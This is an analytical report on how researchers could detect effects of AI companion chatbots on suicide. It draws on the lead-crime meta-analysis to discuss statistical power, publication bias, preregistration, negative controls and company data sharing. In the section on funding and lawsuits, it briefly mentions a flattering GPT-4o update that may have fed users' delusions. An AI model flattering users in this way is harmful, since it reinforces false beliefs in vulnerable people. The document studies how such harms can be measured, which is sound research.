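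The gain from studying a subgroup depends on *p* × √*N*, where *p* is its share of heavy users and *N* is its number of suicides. A group with a quarter of the country's suicides is therefore more informative than the whole population only if its share of heavy users is more than twice the national share. An effect would be hard to detect among under-18s, whose suicide rate is 2.1 per 100,000, or roughly 1,500 deaths a year. Even if 20% of under-18s were heavy users, the heavy users' risk would have to be about 50% higher for a comparison of two years to detect it reliably.

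A result for young adults may not apply to anyone else. People aged 75 and over have the highest suicide rate, at 19.7, and an AI companion may affect an 80-year-old widower quite differently from a student. Researchers would need separate estimates for older people to calculate the effect on the whole population. As with lags and adjustments, they should choose the group before they look at the data on deaths.

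Linked records let researchers compare users with non-users directly, which removes the dilution. To detect a 20% higher risk among heavy users, they would need about 250 suicides in that group. If 5% of people were heavy users, that would require one year of records for about 30 million people. Comparing national rates would take more than 70 times as much data for the same power. But the direct comparison is again subject to selection bias.

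Researchers can also study a more common outcome, such as suicide attempts that lead to emergency care or hospitalisation. Warren and Battle cite a finding that 8.5% of these attempts were fatal. Counting all of these attempts, fatal or not, would give about 12 times as many events as counting deaths, and the smallest detectable change would be about 3.4 times smaller. But attempts and deaths mostly involve different methods. Drug poisoning accounted for 59% of the attempts and 14% of the deaths, while firearms and hanging accounted for 9% of the attempts and 75% of the deaths. A chatbot could therefore prevent thousands of mostly non-fatal overdoses and have almost no effect on the number of suicide deaths.

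## Publication bias, replication and access to data

Significant results from weak studies exaggerate the true effect. Averaging many such results doesn't remove the exaggeration if the insignificant ones go unpublished. By 2019, there was enough research on lead and crime for economists to estimate the size of this distortion.

### Combining 24 studies of lead and crime

In *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, Higney, Hanley and Moro carried out the first meta-analysis of the link between lead and crime, statistically combining the results of many studies. They found 31 papers that estimated the link, but seven, including the study of children in Cincinnati, did not report enough detail to be used. The other 24 contained 542 estimates.

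The studies had measured lead in teeth, blood, air and petrol, and crime in arrests, convictions and police records. To put the estimates on one scale, Higney and colleagues converted them to partial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely lead and crime go together after a study's adjustments:

*partial correlation = t / √(t² + df)*

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, and *df* is roughly the number of observations minus the number of variables. A *t* of 2 gives 2/√100, or 0.20, with 96 degrees of freedom, but only 0.02 with 9,996. For 312 estimates from 11 studies, Higney and colleagues could also calculate an elasticity, the percentage change in crime that goes with a 1% change in lead.

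### How to detect missing results

If journals publish every study of an effect, the small studies scatter widely around the true value and the large ones lie close to it. A funnel plot, which shows the estimates against their precision, is then roughly symmetrical. If small studies with low or negative estimates go unpublished, one side of the funnel is sparse. Chivers (2021) compares the resulting gap to the one on a cartoon wall covered in bullet holes except where the target was standing.

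Higney and colleagues tested for this with a regression:

*estimate = true effect + b × standard error + random error*

An imprecise study needs a large estimate to be significant, so selective publication makes *b* positive. The corrected effect is what the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero. Suppose that three studies report these results:

| Standard error | Estimate | Estimate divided by standard error (*t*) |
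|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 7.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

Their average is 0.31. But all three lie on the line 0.10 + 2 × standard error, so the corrected effect is only 0.10. In practice, researchers divide the whole equation by the standard error, which gives precise studies more weight:

*t = b + true effect × (1 / standard error)*

For the least precise study, this is 2 + 0.10 × 5, or 2.5.

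In the elasticity sample, Higney and colleagues found a corrected effect of 0.11 and a slope *b* of 1.2. Reyes' elasticity for violent crime had a standard error of 0.403, so the regression line predicts an estimate of 0.11 + 1.2 × 0.403, or about 0.59, for a study that imprecise. Reyes reported 0.785. We would therefore expect most of that figure from this literature even if the true elasticity were 0.11.

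A straight-line correction can be too large. If the true effect is 0.10 and journals publish only significant positive results, studies with the three standard errors in the table will on average report 0.10, 0.25 and 0.48. A weighted line through those points gives a corrected effect of 0.06, which is too low. Replacing the standard error with its square gives 0.10. When Higney and colleagues made this change, their elasticity rose from 0.11 to 0.13. The seven methods they tried gave elasticities from −0.06 to 0.15, with five between 0.11 and 0.15.

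The evidence of bias looks much stronger in partial correlations, where the corrected effect is about zero and *b* is 5.0. A review from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, calls the signs of publication bias "extremely strong". But the standard error of a partial correlation depends almost entirely on the number of observations, which is small in studies of cities or states. Those studies also tend to have higher correlations, because averaging removes the differences between individuals. Small samples and large correlations would therefore occur together even if journals had published everything. The elasticities don't have this particular problem, so their weaker evidence of bias is more believable.

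### Comparing 0.16 with 0.01

Higney and colleagues next allowed for 19 characteristics of the estimates, such as whether they adjusted for income. They ran the regression with all 524,288 combinations of these characteristics. The mean partial correlation was 0.16, almost the same as the 0.17 they had found before any correction, but the results clustered near zero and near 0.2.

For the seven studies with quasi-experimental designs, which use natural experiments or similar methods to deal with confounding, the mean was only 0.01. It was 0.25 for studies of areas and 0.03 for studies of individuals. These gaps suggest that confounding inflated the simpler studies. But partial correlations cannot show by how much, as a comparison with the elasticities makes clear:

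| Study | Units compared | Partial correlation | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch baby teeth | Individuals | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Grönqvist and colleagues | Individuals | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| Reyes | States | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Stretesky and Lynch | Counties | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Australian areas | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Stretesky and Lynch's partial correlation is four times as large as the Christchurch study's, but their elasticity is less than a sixth as large. Hall's anomaly involves the same problem.

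Of the 11 studies with elasticities, the five quasi-experimental ones have a simple average of 0.24 and the other six have one of 0.39. Estimates from the better designs still tend to be smaller, but by about two fifths, far less than a factor of 16. Even that difference is uncertain with so few studies.

### How much of the fall in homicide the meta-analysis attributes to lead

The estimated share of the American homicide decline due to lead changed as the paper went through revisions.

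| Version | Elasticity | Share of the homicide decline |
|---|---|---|
| Early working paper | 0.00 to 0.22 | 0–36% |
| January 2022 | 0.11 | About 20% |
| Published in 2022 | 0.09 | 7–28% |

The figures for the early version come from an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does reducing lead exposure limit crime?* (2022). The 10% in the abstract of the January 2022 version is how much the fall in lead reduced homicide. Children's median blood lead fell by 88% between 1976 and 2009, and 0.11 × 88% is about 10%. Homicide fell by 54%, so lead accounts for a little under a fifth of the decline. Higney (2023), in *Life Unleaded*, gives the published range and adds that lead explains 6–20% of the convergence between urban and rural crime rates.

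The change from the first version to the second seems to come from the elasticity alone, because 0.22 × 88/54 reproduces the early upper limit of 36%. The early lower limit of zero came from a subsample of high-quality studies, with elasticities of 0.00 to 0.03. In January 2022, Higney and colleagues considered the elasticity sample too small to divide by quality, so they used all of it, which removed the zero. By the same arithmetic, the published range of 7–28% corresponds to elasticities between about 0.04 and 0.17.

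The arithmetic matters as much as these revisions. Multiplying an elasticity by the percentage change works well for small changes, but not for one as large as 88%. If each successive 1% cut in lead lowers homicide by 0.11%, an 88% cut lowers it by 1 − 0.12^0.11, or 21%. With the same elasticity and data, lead would then explain 38% of the decline instead of 18%.

### Kevin Drum's objections

The journalist Kevin Drum, who did much to popularise the lead-crime hypothesis, replied to the early version in *Has the Lead-Crime Hypothesis Been Debunked?* on his blog, Jabberwocking. He mainly objects that if lead has a large effect on crime, few studies should find a negative effect, so the lack of negative results need not mean that any are missing.

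He is right about this. If the true effect is 0.33, fewer than one in 1,000 studies with a standard error of 0.1 will report a negative estimate, and only about one in 20 with a standard error of 0.2. But the regression does not depend on the number of negative results. If every study estimated the same effect of 0.33 and journals published them all, the precise studies would also cluster around 0.33 and *b* would be zero. Instead, the very large Swedish study found an elasticity of only 0.07. Drum himself notices that the estimates are spread between zero and one, with no clear cluster.

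A better defence of the hypothesis is that the studies did not all estimate the same effect. Swedish children had less lead in their blood than American children, and Grönqvist and colleagues found that lead did little harm below a threshold. The most precise study may therefore have a small estimate because its population was less exposed. The regression cannot distinguish this explanation from publication bias.

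Drum also doubts that anyone would abandon a study of lead and crime after years of work because it found nothing. Two of the 24 studies have negative averages, so null results can get published. But researchers can also select results within a paper. The 24 papers report an average of 23 estimates each, and readers cannot know how many others the researchers tried. Someone who has spent five years on a dataset has a strong incentive to keep looking for a specification that shows an effect.

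In a later post on Jabberwocking, Drum accepts that there is probably some publication bias but questions several details. He thinks the meta-analysis ignores the rise in crime before 1990. This is true of the homicide calculation but not of the 542 estimates, which include Nevin's data from 1960 onwards. He also finds it odd that lead seems to affect non-violent crime more than violent crime, with mean partial correlations of 0.75 and 0.39. He is right to be suspicious, because 14% of the regressions for non-violent crime gave correlations outside the possible range of −1 to 1. Higney and colleagues do not claim a difference between types of crime.

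Drum lists five studies of individuals and writes that all found roughly the expected increase in crime. But the one in Chicago found no increase in arrests, as he had noted in his first post.

The 24 studies include a failed replication, in which Lauritsen, Rezey and Heimer used a survey of victims instead of police records and found no link between lead and violent crime. This check differs from a meta-analysis, which cannot correct an error in crime records that many studies share.

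An appendix to *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis* (2022) shows that only one of the studies, the Swedish one, was large enough to have adequate power to detect a true partial correlation as low as 0.01, the precision-weighted average.

### Publication bias in both directions

Hardly anyone expects lead to prevent crime, so a researcher who got that result might assume it was a mistake and leave it unpublished. Research on AI companions could instead lose its null results, because a finding that chatbots cause or prevent suicide would make headlines, while a finding of no detectable effect would not. If journals published only significant results, in either direction, the funnel plot could be symmetrical but missing the studies in the middle. A regression test for asymmetry would then detect no bias, and the average estimate might even be correct, but almost every published study would be badly wrong.

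The regression also needs some precise studies, because it estimates the corrected effect by extending the line to a standard error of zero. If every study of companions and suicide has a standard error several times the true effect, that estimate will be mostly extrapolation. Preventing results from going missing is much easier than correcting for their absence afterwards.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

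Researchers can preregister a study by publishing their analysis plan before they see the results. A plan for comparing places should name the measure of companion use, the outcome, the lag, the age group, the comparison places and the adjustments. Three measures of use, three lags, four age groups, two outcomes and a choice between numbers and percentages allow 144 different analyses. If companions had no effect, about seven of them would be significant at the 5% level on average.

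A registered analysis plan is most convincing if the outcomes have not happened yet. Researchers who register a plan in 2026 to study suicides in 2027 cannot have adapted it to the results. For older data, the registration date proves little, because the researchers may already have seen the data. A health register could solve this by releasing its data only after a team has deposited its plan.

Some journals go further and accept or reject a paper based on the study plan alone. They then publish accepted studies whatever the result, which removes the incentive to find something striking.

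Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because of its result, but the analysis they commit to can still be a bad one, so they should also report the other reasonable versions. If 130 of 144 versions give a small increase in suicide, the result does not depend on picking one particular version. If the sign changes whenever Microsoft's adoption figures replace OpenAI's, readers need to know that too. Agreement only shows that the result is robust to the choices that vary between versions, so all 144 could still be biased in the same way if they omit the same confounder.

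### Outcomes that chatbots could not affect

A negative control is an outcome that the exposure should not affect but that the suspected confounders would. Feigenbaum and Muller used typhoid deaths as one in their study of lead pipes. For suicide, a researcher might use deaths from alcoholic liver disease, which usually takes many years to develop but shares causes with suicide, such as poverty and poor access to health care. If suicide rose by 6% more in places with many companion users than elsewhere, and deaths from liver disease rose by 5% more, something other than chatbots would probably be responsible for much of the difference in suicide.

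In studies of psychosis, hospital admissions for appendicitis could reveal changes in record-keeping or in how many people a hospital serves. Almost everyone with appendicitis ends up in hospital, so chatbots should have little effect on the number of admissions, though they might persuade some people to see a doctor sooner.

Passing a negative-control test means little if the estimate for the control outcome is imprecise. If the estimated difference in liver deaths is zero but could plausibly be as large as 10%, the test does not rule out a confounder that explains the whole 6% difference in suicide. The control outcome also has to be affected by the same confounders as suicide. A new crisis line would reduce suicide without affecting appendicitis, so using appendicitis as the control would not reveal that confounder.

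### Repeating studies and sharing data between teams

Repeating a study in another country helps most when the local confounders differ. A new crisis line in the United States cannot explain a change in Denmark, although a global recession might affect both. Many people in both countries use the same chatbot, so researchers can examine the same model release in both places.

A second study that finds no significant effect does not necessarily contradict a first that did. Even if the effect is real, a comparison with 34% power, such as the one between two American years with only chance variation, would be significant twice in a row only 12% of the time. Comparing the estimates is a better test. If suicide rises by 1.5% in one country with a standard error of 1 point, and falls by 0.5% in another with a standard error of 2 points, the difference is 2 points with a standard error of 2.2, so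 the two results are compatible.

Independent teams can also analyse the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams one dataset and asked them whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and 20 teams found a statistically significant effect. Most published studies report only one team's answer, so readers can't tell how much it depends on that team's choices of method. The conflicting estimates of how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers suggest that research on chatbots has the same problem.

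Another option is for one team to explore data from half of the counties and a second team to test the findings on the other half. This guards against accidental patterns, but halving the data makes the smallest detectable change about 41% larger when chance is the only source of variation. For suicide, that increase may be too large, and it would be better to wait for another year of data on deaths.

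### Who holds the usage data

None of these safeguards can replace data on who uses chatbots for companionship. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Character.AI and other companies hold their own chatbot logs. They have mostly shared aggregate figures that outside researchers can seldom check, such as Microsoft's county estimates, OpenAI's message topics and Anthropic's breakdowns by purpose. When the psychiatrist John Torous testified to Congress in November 2025 about signs of suicide planning among ChatGPT users, he relied on OpenAI's own estimate, according to Eck (2026).

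Outside researchers have far fewer conversations to study than companies do. Researchers at Stanford ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots, but had logs from only 19 people for studying real conversations linked to harm. Users can usually export their conversations and donate them to researchers without a company's permission. But people who donate because they feel harmed are not a representative sample of users.

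Researchers could compare places and dates without reading any conversations. A company could publish monthly user counts by region, age group and purpose, combining small areas to protect privacy, and report the error rates of the classifier that assigns purposes. It could also publish a list of past experiments that randomly assigned users to different versions, and of model changes, with the exact date each change reached each country. That list would be easy to produce and might be more useful than another year of user counts, because researchers could use it to find natural experiments.

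If a company can see the results before deciding whether to allow publication, it can create publication bias that a funnel plot would not reveal. Contracts should let the company check for private information but not veto findings. They should also guarantee the same data to a second team, even if the company expects that team to be critical.

### Funding and lawsuits

A company has an interest in research that makes its product look safe, but it may also have a reason to do no research at all. If OpenAI analysed its test of the flattering GPT-4o update and found more delusions among users of the new version, families could use the result in court. Lawsuits can also make public internal documents that no researcher could have obtained, though a settlement may keep them sealed. Lawyers on either side select the conversations that become public this way because they are useful to their case.

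Research on lead went through similar conflicts. In 1991, two psychologists accused Herbert Needleman, who had linked lead to lower intelligence in children, of scientific misconduct. All three had been expert witnesses in a lawsuit over lead pollution, with Needleman on the opposing side. A hearing board at his university cleared him the following year. An opponent in a lawsuit may still find a real mistake, so the best protection is to make data and code available to other researchers before a court case depends on them.

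Companies could pay into a common fund and let an independent board choose the projects. Campaign groups that fund research should not choose the projects either, because an organisation that exists to oppose a harm also has an interest in the findings.

### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

The AI Psychological Research Coalition is the most ambitious attempt so far to organise this research. It held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that the organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities. Chatterjee's *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (2026) reports that psychologists met with lawyers, parents and advocacy groups.

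The participants agreed on seven areas for urgent research: mental illness (including crises and deaths), cognition, social relationships, emotion and identity, dependency, knowledge and information, and child development. They also agreed to build shared research infrastructure, coordinate with industry, work on safety tests and keep a literature review that they would update as evidence arrives. The coalition plans to coordinate funding opportunities and public relations support for research teams and policy groups.

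Shared infrastructure could be very useful if it includes a standard survey question about companionship and a common system for donating conversations. The literature review could reduce publication bias if it lists studies when researchers register them, so that readers can see which ones never reported results. Public relations support could increase the bias, since journalists will be more interested in a study that finds harm than in one that finds no effect. SmarterArticles' account of the plan does not mention preregistration, negative controls or independent reanalysis.

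The coalition's backers give it a further reason to adopt such safeguards. When it launched in February as the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, its supporters included the Center for Humane Technology and Fairplay (2026), which campaigns to protect children from technology companies. The coalition also invited adults to report significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged use of AI. People could report improvements, but they are less likely to do so to a coalition with "harms" in its name. The later name is more neutral, but the conference release is still titled *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda to Address AI's Psychological Harms*.

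Campaigners can be right about a neglected problem, as some were about lead, but policy can also get ahead of the evidence. In Senate testimony in September 2025, Mitch Prinstein, one of the coalition's organisers, acknowledged that several of the papers he cited were preprints or preliminary data. Relying on early results is understandable when a technology spreads so quickly, but they are also the most likely to come from small studies.

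Other groups have proposed priorities that overlap with the coalition's. According to SmarterArticles, a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, and covering all generative AI rather than only mental health products. In July, a position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* called for comparative trials and standardised safety tests. Researchers could begin tracking outcomes now, without settling whether chatbots are an emergency. For example, adding a question about companionship to a survey in 2027 would provide a baseline for products released in 2028.
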